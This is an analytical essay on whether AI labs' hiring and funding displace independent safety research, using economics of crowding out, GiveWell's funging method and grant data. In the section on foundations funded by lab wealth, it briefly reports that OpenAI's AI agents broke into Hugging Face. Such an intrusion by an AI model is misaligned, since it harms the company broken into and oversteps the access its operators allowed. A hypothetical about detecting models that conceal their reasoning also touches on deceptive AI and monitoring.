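A nonprofit with a grant for five posts and dozens of good applicants is roughly in that position. The grant fixes both the pay and the number of posts, so pay can't adjust to bring supply and demand into line. When Maya leaves, the nonprofit hires the best applicant it had turned away, so it still has five researchers and loses the difference between her work and her replacement's.

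If Maya's work is worth 1.5, the value of an independent unit in the earlier examples, and her successor's is worth 1.2, the nonprofit loses 0.3. That equals the loss of a fifth of a post, so d × vI in the net-effect identity is 0.3 and the equivalent d is 0.2. If the successor's work were worth only 0.5, the loss would be 1 and the equivalent d would be 0.67. A queue for the post guarantees that someone will fill it, but doesn't determine whether their work will be worth 1.2 or 0.5.

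Entry-level programmes can have far more applicants than places. MATS, which trains new safety researchers, received 429 applications for its winter 2023–24 research phase and accepted 15 per cent of them. It had just cut the stipend from $40 an hour to $30, because many former scholars said they would have come for less, and it heard of only one person who was deterred by the cut. The saving paid for about 18 more places. MATS warned that its former scholars were a biased sample, since people who found the stipend too low would never have joined. Still, if a programme can cut pay by a quarter and continue to reject most applicants, pay is not what limits the number of beginners.

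Having many applicants does little to help fill senior posts. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025 and found that organisations had too few senior people to supervise the juniors who wanted to join. Even when they had money, many would hire only people who needed little supervision. They preferred candidates who had already worked with someone they trusted, because they could not risk a bad hire. The field therefore has many applicants and unfilled posts at the same time, and a nonprofit that loses its research lead may get 200 applications and appoint nobody.

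These interviews were mostly about technical work, and MATS Research called the result a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. MATS also has a stake in the subject, since training programmes like its own are one proposed remedy. But the finding fits what 80,000 Hours had said about highly specialised jobs in general, that an employer with unusual requirements may stay short of staff.

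Some lab posts hardly affect the independent field. According to the same interviews, labs separate research posts from implementation posts, which turn safety ideas into parts of a working product. For implementation, they rely heavily on existing engineers who know the company's systems. When a lab moves one of its own engineers onto such work, the nonprofits lose nobody and d is close to 0, although the lab's other projects lose an engineer. A single d for all lab safety posts would average cases as different as this one and Maya's.

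### What researchers would otherwise have done

MATS asked the scholars in its winter 2023–24 programme what they would have done without it. Twenty-four per cent said they would have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13 per cent said they would have done it with one. Another 21 per cent would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13 per cent would have taken classes.

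So up to 37 per cent would have been doing alignment research anyway. If a lab fellowship drew on the same people, and research without a mentor is worth half as much as research with one, each fellow would displace about a quarter of a unit of independent work (0.24 × 0.5 + 0.13). This estimate is rough at best, because the answers are almost three years old and people can be wrong about what they would have done. One scholar expected that they would otherwise have taken a job as a research engineer at an AI lab, but admitted that this might not have been realistic.

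The answers also describe a single winter, and a fellowship's larger effect may be on where people go afterwards. On its page for new applicants, Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship since early 2025 and that over 35 per cent of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full time. In an earlier advertisement, for the cohorts that began in May and July 2026, Anthropic said that over 40 per cent of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. The two percentages cover different groups of fellows, so the difference between them does not show how many people turned down an offer.

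If the 35 per cent applied to all 200 fellows, about 70 would have joined Anthropic, a lot of people in a field with perhaps several hundred technical researchers outside the labs. This figure alone doesn't show how many were displaced, because without the fellowship some of the 70 would still have joined Anthropic or another lab, and some would have stayed in ordinary software jobs. Independent research lost only those who would otherwise have gone to a nonprofit.

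Anthropic says that it has supported many more fellows to work full time on safety at other organisations, but it does not give a number or say how many of those organisations are labs. If the fellowship brought ten new people into the field and three of them joined nonprofits, it would have increased independent work even though most of its fellows did not go to nonprofits.

A useful survey would ask applicants, before they know whether they have a place, which jobs they expect to take if they don't get the fellowship. It would then follow the people who get in and those who narrowly miss. Anthropic has the list of applicants and could do this more cheaply than anyone else.

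### Senior researchers and AI agents

Because supervisors are scarce, a nonprofit that loses one can also lose some of the work of the people she supervised. Suppose that Maya supervises three juniors and that each of them gets half as much done without her. If she leaves for a lab, the nonprofit loses her own unit of work and one and a half units of theirs, so a single lab post has displaced 2.5 units.

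Her work at the lab can offset part of this. If the lab gives her three newcomers to supervise, and each does a unit of safety research that would not otherwise have happened, lab work grows by four units. The loss per added lab unit is then 2.5 / 4, or about 0.63. Lab researchers also supervise people outside labs, as several MATS mentors did in 2023–24, so a senior researcher who joins a lab can still give some help to independent researchers. However, 74 per cent of the mentors who answered MATS's survey said that mentoring had taken time from their own projects.

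AI agents that can run experiments and write code are likely to widen the gap between senior and junior posts. Interviewees told MATS Research that experienced engineers get much more out of these tools than beginners do. Experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed generated code, which beginners often accept and leave for others to rewrite. Some teams at leading AI companies said their working methods had changed completely within three years.

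Agents make replacement easier for routine work. A nonprofit that loses a junior engineer can spend her salary on computing time and have agents run most of the experiments, as long as it has access to a capable enough model and still has someone to check the results. Hiring the engineer away may then cause almost no displacement. In the formula, this has the same effect as a very elastic supply of routine labour.

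The supply of people who can choose the right experiment and spot a wrong result has not become more elastic, and each of them now directs more work. Suppose Maya and her agents produce four units of research a year at the nonprofit and would produce eight with the lab's larger computing budget. If she moves, independent research loses four units a year and the lab gains eight, so d is 0.5 when measured in output but 1 when measured in posts. As agents take over more of the work, the number of researchers will become a worse measure of how much research either side has lost.

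Agents may also reduce the future supply of senior researchers. The organisations in the MATS interviews expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and to place more value on judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. People usually acquire that judgement by doing junior work under supervision. If nonprofits stop offering such work because agents are cheaper, fewer experienced people will be available to replace those who leave for labs in the 2030s. Displacement at the senior level may then not fall over time, although the simple model predicts that it will.

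## Whether lab money displaces other funders' money

A nonprofit can replace a researcher who leaves for a lab only if it still has money to pay someone. That money usually comes from foundations and governments, which may change their plans when a lab starts giving. If a lab pays for a project that a foundation was about to support, the foundation can spend its money on something else. Funders call this funging, from "fungible", and it can offset part of a gift's effect even when nobody changes jobs.

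### Donors who care only about the total

In the simplest theory of gifts to a public good, donors offset one another completely. A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, as published safety research does. If wealth moves from one donor to another, the first gives less, the second gives more, and the total stays the same. Warr proved this neutrality result in 1983, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended the proof in 1986.

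Suppose two foundations have $60 million each, and each wants the total spent on safety research to equal what it keeps for its other causes. Each gives $20 million, so the total is $40 million and each has $40 million left. If $10 million then moves from the first foundation to the second, the first cuts its gift to $10 million and the second raises its gift to $30 million. The total is still $40 million, and each foundation still has $40 million left.

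A little algebra shows why. Let G be the total given and W the foundations' combined wealth. Each foundation keeps an amount equal to G, so together they keep 2G, which must equal their wealth minus their gifts:

2G = W − G

So G = W / 3, which is $40 million when W is $120 million. How the two foundations divide the $120 million doesn't enter the equation. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) prove the general case in much the same way in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. The result holds even if donors have quite different preferences, as long as each wants a larger total when it has more to spend.

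The result holds only if the money moves between people who already give and nobody loses so much that they stop giving. A tax on donors that pays for the same good meets these conditions if it takes less from each donor than the donor was giving. Donors then cut their gifts by exactly the amount of the tax. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists this among the findings that surprised economists at the time.

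Lab money usually comes from investors and customers, so it doesn't make foundations poorer. If a lab adds $10 million to the example, the foundations' gifts come to G − 10, and the equation becomes 2G = 120 − (G − 10). The total rises to $43.3 million, but the foundations cut their gifts by $6.7 million, so the displacement fraction d is 0.67 in dollars. With ten such foundations it would be 0.91, because each would rely on the other nine as well as the lab. Donors who care only about the total can therefore offset most of a lab's gift, even without strict neutrality.

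Another assumption of the model is that a dollar does the same good whoever gives it. A foundation that values lab-funded research half as much as independent research has less reason to cut its own gifts. The model also requires donors to know what others give, but large safety grants often become public only after they are made. Barbieri and Malueg showed that when donors have private information about their own means, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one.

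In the best-known reply to the neutrality result, *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, Andreoni (1990) argued that donors also get satisfaction from their own gifts, which he called a warm glow. Someone else's gift can't replace that satisfaction, so crowding out is incomplete. He considered the simpler model's predictions extreme and implausible.

A foundation's staff may care about something similar, because they run programmes and want credit for what those programmes achieve. Many foundations also set a budget for each cause in advance. If a lab pays for a project that a foundation would have funded from its $50 million safety budget, the programme officer funds the next project on the list and still spends $50 million. The lab's money has replaced the foundation's on one project without reducing the foundation's total spending on safety.

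### What happened when charities received grants

*Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) uses the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002 to study how far private donations fell when a charity received a government grant, and whether they fell because donors chose to give less or because charities asked for less.

A simple comparison suggests that donations hardly change when government grants do, but it could miss any crowding out because an event such as a hurricane can increase both at once. Andreoni and Payne therefore looked at changes in grants that accompanied changes in the seniority of a state's members of Congress, which donors have little reason to care about. For fundraising, they used changes in charities' debts and in the cost of their premises.

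They found that a $1,000 grant reduced private donations by $757. Charities cut their fundraising by $141, which lost them roughly $800 in gifts because each dollar of fundraising had been bringing in about $5.64. Apart from that loss, donors gave about $41 more. Since the charity also saved the $141, it had $384 more to spend on its work than it would have had without the grant.

These figures are less precise than they look. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly $180 to $1,340 for the fall in donations. Leaving out one type of charity at a time gave estimates between 55 and 77 per cent, while adding environmental or youth charities raised the estimate above 120 per cent. The finding that most of the fall came from reduced fundraising was more robust.

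A safety nonprofit could behave in the same way. Writing proposals takes senior staff time, so a director with a two-year lab grant may skip the next foundation deadline. A lab could discourage this by requiring the nonprofit to keep raising money elsewhere, as Andreoni and Payne suggested for government grants. But they also noted that a gift one charity doesn't ask for may go to another. If the foundation gives the money to another safety group, the field's total income does not fall.

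*Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014) found that grants funded by National Lottery tickets in the United Kingdom did not crowd out charities' other income. The study covered 5,071 applications and compared the incomes of successful and unsuccessful charities, with a separate analysis of those that had only just succeeded or failed. There was some sign that the grants attracted additional income for medium-sized charities, and the evidence of a benefit was strongest for charities with incomes below £1 million.

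Andreoni and colleagues suggested that small charities had fewer other ways to raise similar sums, and that most of the grants paid for distinct and often new activities. Many safety groups are also small and apply for money for a particular project. But their other funders are a few specialist foundations that know the field well. The same paper cites evidence that foundations give less to a charity that has won a government grant, perhaps because they are well informed and don't need the grant as a sign of quality. So neither the American study's 75 per cent nor the British study's zero is a reliable estimate for safety research.

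### GiveWell's method

GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities, mostly in global health, estimates case by case what other funders would have done without a gift. It looks at funging, where a gift replaces money that another funder would have spent on the programme, and at leverage, where a gift causes another funder to spend money on the programme that they would otherwise have spent elsewhere.

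GiveWell illustrates leverage with an imaginary charity that spends $5,000 on pills. Its purchase causes the government to spend another $5,000 distributing them, and the pills save 1,000 lives. Without the charity, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives. GiveWell has counted such cases in three ways over the years.

| Method | Cost counted | Lives counted | Cost per life |
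|---|---|---|---|
| All money counted equally (2011) | $10,000 | 1,000 | $10.00 |
| Government money discounted by half (2014–16) | $7,500 | 1,000 | $7.50 |
| Only the charity's money, minus the lives the government would have saved (from late 2017) | $5,000 | 750 | $6.67 |

The last method measures what changes when the charity spends its $5,000. The pills save 1,000 lives, and subtracting the 250 that the government would have saved leaves a net gain of 750.

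The method works for funging too. If the government would have bought the pills had the charity not done so, the pills save 1,000 lives either way. The charity's gift only frees $5,000 of government money, which saves 250 lives. The cost per life is now $20, three times as high, even though the pill programme is the same.

Whether lab money displaces another funder's money depends on what that funder would have done without it, and the funder has a reason to be vague about this. GiveWell warned in *Leverage in charity* (2011) that a donor may think its gift is attracting other funders' money when those funders are getting the donor to pay costs they would have covered themselves. A charity could ask 50 million people for a dollar each, on condition that all the others gave, and tell each of them that their dollar had raised $50 million. GiveWell knew of no reliable way to tell who was influencing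 whom. Economists sometimes use the Shapley value for the separate problem of dividing the credit so that the shares add up to the whole.

By 2024, GiveWell was estimating the probability of each way other funders might respond. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* gives the example of a programme that protects children from malaria during the rainy season. GiveWell thought that if it did not fund the programme in Sokoto State, Nigeria, there was a 20 per cent chance that one of the two largest global malaria funders would. In Togo, it put the chance at 65 per cent. It also estimated that one of those funders, the Global Fund, would get about 14 per cent as much value from its other spending.

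A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. If q is the probability that another funder would step in, and r is the value of that funder's alternative spending as a fraction of the programme's value, the share of the programme's value that a gift really adds is

(1 − q) + q × r

With r at 0.14, the share is 0.83 in Sokoto and 0.44 in Togo, so funging alone makes a gift in Togo about half as valuable as one in Sokoto. GiveWell's full estimates put a gift at about 30 times the value of cash transfers in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo. This gap is larger because other conditions differ too.

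One reader, Angelo Tomedi, asked why GiveWell had chosen a probability of 20 per cent rather than 1 or 80, whether its numbers were arbitrary, and why it did not use ranges. A staff member agreed that the probabilities were subjective guesses, and explained that GiveWell needs a single best guess to decide on a grant, though its detailed reports also give 25th and 75th percentiles. The staff member added that GiveWell had occasionally checked what happened to programmes it decided not to fund, and hoped to do so more often.

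Ben Millwood asked whether GiveWell treated other funders' displaced money as wasted. He suspected that an organisation devoted to malaria would have a next-best project nearly as good as its best one. The reply was that GiveWell does assign the money a value, which for the Global Fund is about 4.5 times that of cash transfers.

Millwood's point applies strongly to AI safety. A foundation that gives only to safety research will probably spend displaced money on another safety project. If that project is 80 per cent as valuable, r is 0.8, and a lab's gift still adds 80 per cent of its apparent value even if displacement is certain. If the money would otherwise go to a cause the estimator thinks nearly worthless, the gift adds almost nothing if displacement is certain. So r can matter more than the probability q, although arguments about crowding out usually concern q.

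### OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, runs the Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a grant of $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, to the fund. OpenAI said the grant would pay for more of the good proposals that reviewers had already assessed, and would not create a new programme or influence how UK AISI selected projects.

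According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund's first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 for full applications and funded 60 of those. The fund started in July 2025 with over £15 million and had reached £27 million by the time of these awards.

OpenAI described typical grants as between £50,000 and £1 million. If the average is £400,000, £5.6 million would pay for 14 projects. If there was a 30 per cent chance that other funders would have covered half of OpenAI's contribution had it given nothing, the expected displacement is 15 per cent (0.3 × 0.5), or about two projects. On these assumptions, the other 12 would not have been funded without OpenAI.

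The average grant size and the 30 per cent are both assumptions. If the whole £27 million went to the first 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000 and OpenAI's money would pay for about 12 projects instead of 14. The average would be lower if UK AISI kept some of the money for the next round it plans. There is even less evidence for the 30 per cent, because nobody outside the fund knows what the other backers would have done without OpenAI's money. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

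| Chance that others would step in | Share they would cover | Expected displacement | Additional projects out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | half | 5% | 13.3 |
| 30% | half | 15% | 11.9 |
| 50% | all | 50% | 7.0 |
| 80% | all | 80% | 2.8 |

The figure of 12 is also an average of two outcomes. Under the original assumptions, there is a 70 per cent chance that all 14 projects are additional and a 30 per cent chance that only seven are.

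The queue of reviewed proposals is evidence for OpenAI's claim. If reviewers judged some of the 41 unsuccessful shortlisted proposals good enough to fund, the programme was short of money rather than ideas, and it could use another £5.6 million at once. A new lab programme with no applicants would have to find projects first, and might recruit researchers who already had independent grants.

But UK AISI does not report how many of the 41 failed on quality. We also can't tell from a queue what would have happened to the marginal projects without OpenAI's money. UK AISI might have found another backer, or the applicants might have tried again in the next round. If a good proposal has a one in three chance of finding money in each later year, it has about a 70 per cent chance of finding it within three years. OpenAI's grant would then mostly have brought the work forward, which is valuable if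 powerful AI is coming soon, but the grant would have added less than it seems to.

Grant recipients differ in what they would have done without the money. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to develop safer AI systems, received one award and would probably have continued some of its work with other funding. Another award went to a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who might have worked on other topics in economics without it. In that case, the fund has brought new people into safety research.

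In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied all applications for standard grants from the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent, which implies that researchers would have published about 14 papers without it. Jacob and Lefgren thought this was probably because rejected applicants found money elsewhere.

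Safety researchers have fewer funders to turn to, so they may find it harder to replace a grant. A count of publications also doesn't show what the papers were about. An economist who fails to get money from UK AISI may publish just as many papers, but on auctions, and AI safety still loses all the work she had proposed.

OpenAI's money could also have attracted other funders. Its £5.6 million made up nearly half of the £12 million in new money that UK AISI announced with the first awards, and Microsoft and several nonprofit and public backers joined at the same time. If another backer gave £1 million because OpenAI did, and would otherwise have spent it outside the field, that money would fund two and a half projects at £400,000 each, more than the two counted as displaced in the estimate. The existing backers could equally have persuaded OpenAI to join.

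The claim that OpenAI does not influence selection bears on how valuable the 14 projects are, not on how many are additional. If UK AISI chooses the topics and OpenAI has no say over publication, the projects are much closer to independent work than OpenAI's own fellowships are. But OpenAI supplies about a fifth of the £27 million, and UK AISI may hesitate to offend a backer of that size before the next funding round. Anthropic is another backer, so researchers whose work embarrasses either lab have some reason to wonder whether their funding will be renewed.

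### Where displaced money goes

Under the original assumptions, OpenAI's grant frees about £840,000 of other funders' money. If those funders spend it on independent safety projects that are 80 per cent as valuable, the field loses the equivalent of £168,000, or 3 per cent of the grant. The 15 per cent displacement would then make little difference to whether the grant was worthwhile.

Displacement can even make the field more independent. Labs have little reason to fund campaigns for stricter regulation or investigations of their own conduct. If labs pay for interpretability research that a foundation used to support, the foundation can spend more on such campaigns and investigations. If a unit of its interpretability work was worth 1.2 and a unit of its new work is worth 1.5, measured as in the earlier examples, each displaced unit produces a gain of 0.3, even though labs now fund a larger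 share of interpretability research.

But a foundation might instead decide that technical safety is well funded and leave AI altogether. Or it might pay for researchers to work on a lab's premises, where they can use unreleased models but need the lab's permission to publish. Much of the resulting work would no longer be independent, even though a foundation was paying for it.

Even when other funders move their money somewhere useful, the subject they leave can become vulnerable to cuts by the labs. If foundations stop funding interpretability because the labs pay for it, and a lab cuts its budget five years later, the foundations may no longer employ anyone who can judge interpretability proposals. The research groups may also have stopped applying to them, like the charities that cut their fundraising. GiveWell acknowledged that its calculations of leverage and funging cover only the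 short term and leave out how a programme will be funded later. That omission could be serious for lab money, because its supply can change with a company's plans.

### Foundations whose wealth comes from labs

So far, the other funders have been independent of the labs, but they may become less so. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told the news site Semafor that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this is a modelled projection, not a commitment, and that it depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing planned stock market listings.

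Berger's figure covers all philanthropy, and most of the money may go to medicine, education or the arts. If 1 per cent went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year. Safety funders would compete for good projects, and nearly every strong proposal that a lab declined to fund might find another backer. Lab grants would therefore displace more of other funders' money and add less to total funding. Because experienced researchers would still be scarce, much of the new money might go on higher salaries.

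Stan worries that scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought Redwood in to help investigate how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If Redwood's future grants came from people with large holdings in OpenAI, a damaging report could reduce the wealth those donors would use to fund Redwood's next investigation.

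A listing could also weaken that tie, because it lets shareholders sell. If an early Anthropic employee puts $50 million of shares into a charitable fund and then sells them to buy a mix of other investments, her charitable money no longer depends on Anthropic's success, so a fall in its share price would not force her fund to cancel a grant. Her remaining shares, her friends at the company and her belief in its mission may still influence her.

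The OpenAI Foundation has a much closer connection to a lab. Observer (2026) reported that it holds 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in March 2026, and planned to give away at least $1 billion that year. It gave about $7.6 million in 2024. A 10 per cent fall in the value of the stake would cost the foundation $13 billion, thirteen times the minimum it planned to give in 2026. Bret Taylor chairs the foundation and became OpenAI's chair in 2023.

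Only part of the OpenAI Foundation's money will go to research on safer models. Its AI resilience programme also covers protecting young users and preparing for biological threats, and other programmes fund medical research and civil society. In September 2026 the foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had joined its board. He may improve its choice of safety projects, but the foundation still has a financial interest in OpenAI.

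Whether grants like these belong in the baseline depends on the decision in question. If OpenAI is deciding whether to fund one more fellowship, they belong in it, because the foundation's wealth and most of its grants exist either way. Someone judging whether the labs as a whole have been good for safety research has to imagine a world without the labs, where the wealth behind these grants would not exist either.

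It is harder to decide whether to count grants from foundations with lab wealth as independent. Suppose labs add 10 units of safety work, and in response these foundations cut four units and other funders cut two. If all six lost units count as independent, d (the independent work lost per unit of lab-funded work added) is 6/10, or 0.6. If the foundations' four units count as lab-funded, lab-funded work has grown by only six units and independent work has shrunk by two, so d is 2/6, or about 0.33.

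With the illustrative values used earlier, the break-even fraction is 0.53. The first way of counting gives a net effect of −0.1 per added lab unit, and the second gives +0.3 per unit of net growth in lab work, so the same changes in funding look harmful or beneficial depending on how they are counted.

An estimate can avoid the problem by listing work paid for by lab wealth separately and giving it a value between that of lab work and that of fully independent work. The value should be higher when the donor has sold its shares in the lab, lets researchers choose their topics and decide what to publish, and is one of several funders they could turn to. By these criteria, the employee's charitable fund would be close to an independent foundation, and the OpenAI Foundation would be closer to OpenAI.

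## Whether lab research narrows or widens what independents study

A lab can change what independent researchers study without hiring any of them or affecting their grants. Suppose Priya, who works at a nonprofit, has spent a year on a method for detecting when a model conceals its reasoning. A lab then announces that ten people will work on the same problem. Priya keeps her job and her grant, but she expects the lab to finish first, so she moves to another topic. Independent research has lost a project, but the displacement fraction d is 0 whether it is measured in posts or dollars.

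Independent researchers move towards the labs' topics. A student who hopes to work at a lab has a reason to choose a subject the lab hires for. A nonprofit may pick a subject because a lab's grant programme covers it, or because papers that extend a lab's latest result tend to get noticed. This can happen even if nobody at the labs wants independents to change direction.

### Duplication and second opinions

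Priya's decision may be a good one. If her method is nearly the same as the lab's, the lab will produce it with or without her, and she can do more good on a problem that nobody else is studying.

If Priya's method works differently from the lab's, the field loses a second check. Suppose each method fails to detect hidden reasoning in 20 per cent of the models that have it. If the failures are unrelated, both methods miss only 4 per cent of those models (0.2 × 0.2), so adding hers reduces the share missed by 16 percentage points. If half of the lab's failures have a cause that also defeats Priya's method, both miss about 11 per cent, and adding hers reduces the share missed by 9 points. Another team using the lab's own method would miss the same models and add almost nothing.

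Even repeating the same study can be useful if the person doing it has no stake in the result. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Meta, the owner of Facebook. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they accepted results with up to a 10 per cent probability of arising by chance if there were no real effect. Studies of possible harm around the 2020 US election, on which Meta collaborated with outsiders, used a stricter test. One of them found that people who left the platform voted for Trump 2.6 per cent less, a result that did not pass the stricter test but would have passed the one Meta had used for benefits.

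Independents also can't easily tell whether a lab has covered a topic, because a lab can announce work without having results, and its staff usually need approval to publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no research published by Facebook on failed measures against hate speech, although some of the company's measures had presumably failed. If labs publish mainly their successes, Priya may give up a topic that the lab has quietly abandoned, and someone else may spend a year on an experiment that the lab already knows doesn't work.

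### How readily researchers change topic

The US National Institutes of Health runs funding competitions on narrow subjects, such as brain tumours in children. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these competitions to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies. He compared each competition's aims with scientists' earlier papers and looked at who applied.

Most of those who applied already worked on something similar. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that being among the 1 per cent of scientists whose work was closest to the topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. Money mattered much less, and Myers estimated that scientists would need four times the expected grant money to accept a project one standard deviation further from their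 earlier work. For someone who had tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, one standard deviation is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and developing a DNA vaccine against the monkey version of HIV.

This evidence about applicants mostly shows selection, since the money went to people who were already close to the topic. But Myers also found some redirection. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers 2019) describes a comparison of scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the competition. Both effects faded after four or five years. Because the winners published more in total, some of the new work may have added to their old research rather than replaced it.

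Myers estimated that it takes about $4 million to change a scientist's research by 30 per cent, more than any common type of NIH grant provides. The figure is probably far too high for AI safety. Biomedical researchers often need new equipment that costs over $100,000, whereas someone who moves from one kind of model testing to another can use the same computers. Independents can therefore change topic for less money, and labs can redirect them for less too.

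Some changes are still expensive. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17, about research with human participants. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. After losing a major grant, another gave up a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. In every discipline, respondents valued research with people more than they practised it.

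The main obstacles respondents reported were lack of time, which scored 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, and lack of funding, which scored 2.3. Career worries scored only 0.9. Some interviewees worried about companies' influence, but others described university supervisors who discouraged research with people. The survey shows that independent researchers' choices can be narrow for reasons that have little to do with labs, and a good baseline has to include those reasons. It covered mainly academics and one type of research, so it can't show how far labs influence topics in general.

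Labs should influence new graduates most, because they have not yet built the skills and reputations that tie established researchers to a topic. If so, a survey that asks experienced independents whether a lab has changed their research may find almost no effect, even if most of their students choose topics with a lab job in mind. The effect would build up slowly and could last for a whole career.

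### Researchers who stay away

The best evidence that a dominant group can keep others out comes from the deaths of leading scientists. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared the scientists' subfields with similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

After a scientist died, papers in the subfield by former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Within five years, the rise fully offset the fall. Most of the new authors were outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield. They worked on its central questions but drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

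This is evidence of displacement rather than selection, because the scientist's death changed what outsiders did. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that leading scientists had kept people out by controlling grants or journals. The prospect of challenging such a person seems to have been enough to deter outsiders. But after the death, fewer outsiders entered the field when the scientist's closest collaborators could limit access to money or publication.

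If the effect works the same way in reverse, a dominant scientist's group eventually displaces about one outside paper for each paper it adds to the subfield, so d is close to 1 there. But the outsiders who stayed away were presumably doing research elsewhere, so d for science as a whole could be close to 0. Similarly, a lab that dominates interpretability could drive independents into other safety topics without reducing their number. The field would still lose the fresh approaches they might have brought to interpretability.

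Azoulay and colleagues warned against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as particle physics, where research needs expensive equipment and very large teams. Research on the most capable AI models shares some of these features. Outsiders may stay away because they can't get access to the models, in which case they wouldn't enter even if a lab's best-known researcher left.

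### Citations and topics in AI research

Researchers might also follow labs because lab-funded papers attract more attention. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences up to 2022 and identified their funders from the acknowledgements. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers with no stated funding. The share of papers that acknowledged company funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022.

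The gap gives an ambitious student a reason to build on company research, but it doesn't show that anyone changed topic because of it. Companies may fund people who were already successful, and they can pay for larger experiments, which could explain some of the gap. The method may also count a paper by a lab's own employees as unfunded if the paper doesn't thank a funder.

Gnewuch and Ruas describe company-funded AI research as insular because it cites other company-funded papers more often than the average paper does. The difference is only about 2 per cent, and both unfunded papers and those with other funding favoured their own group even more strongly. Company-funded papers also concentrated their references slightly more, with the ten most-cited fields receiving 77 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in papers with other funding and 72 per cent in unfunded papers. These figures are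 weak evidence that company funding narrows research, and they cover AI as a whole rather than safety.

Counting the topics of labs' safety papers has a similar limit. If labs publish a lot about testing models and very little about regulation, the count shows what labs prefer to study, but not whether independents gave up work on regulation as a result or moved into it because the labs had left it alone. Finding out would require tracking what independents study before and after a lab enters a subject, and comparing that with their work in similar subjects that no lab has entered.

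### Selective funding

Labs can also change what the field studies without persuading anyone to change topic. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a process they call industrial selection, in which a company funds scientists whose views and methods already suit it and doesn't interfere with their work. The scientists are sincere and would have reached the same conclusions without the money. But the money helps them publish, their publications help them win promotion, and seniority gives them more influence over which questions others take seriously.

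Suppose 100 researchers work on AI safety outside the labs. Fifty test models for dangerous behaviour, and the other 50, the critics, study whether the labs' plans for making AI safe could work. A lab gives unconditional grants to 40 per cent of the testers. With the extra money, each of these testers trains two successors, while everyone else trains one. The lab again funds 40 per cent of the testers in the next generation.

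After two generations there are 98 testers and still 50 critics, so the critics' share of the field has fallen from half to about a third. If there are only 100 posts and the successors compete for them on equal terms, there will be 66 testers and 34 critics. This happens without anyone changing their mind or any lab hiring a critic. If the lab then ends the grants, all 100 researchers are independent again, so a headcount shows no displacement even though critics have lost nearly a third of their posts.

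Company funding often coincides with results that suit the company. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite evidence that scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer, and that reviewers with money from the soda industry were more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. This pattern could arise because companies chose scientists who already agreed with them or because the money influenced the scientists' judgement. The article draws on earlier cases and has no new data, so it shows that selective funding can distort a field but not how much it has distorted AI safety.

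A company can also fund sound research that draws attention away from its product. Coca-Cola paid for studies of how inactivity contributes to obesity. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on discouraging users from sharing misinformation, which emphasized users' behavior rather than the design of the platforms. An AI lab might similarly pay for research on how criminals misuse its models and leave others to ask whether it releases models too quickly. That research could be excellent and still mislead policymakers about where most of the risk lies.

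But every funder selects which researchers to support. A foundation that believes advanced AI is likely to escape human control will support researchers who agree, and they too will train successors. If a lab chooses researchers because their methods work, supporting them helps the field. Selection does the most harm when a researcher's chance of a grant depends on whether the results are likely to serve the funder's commercial interests, and when few other funders have different interests.

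### How lab research brings in independent work

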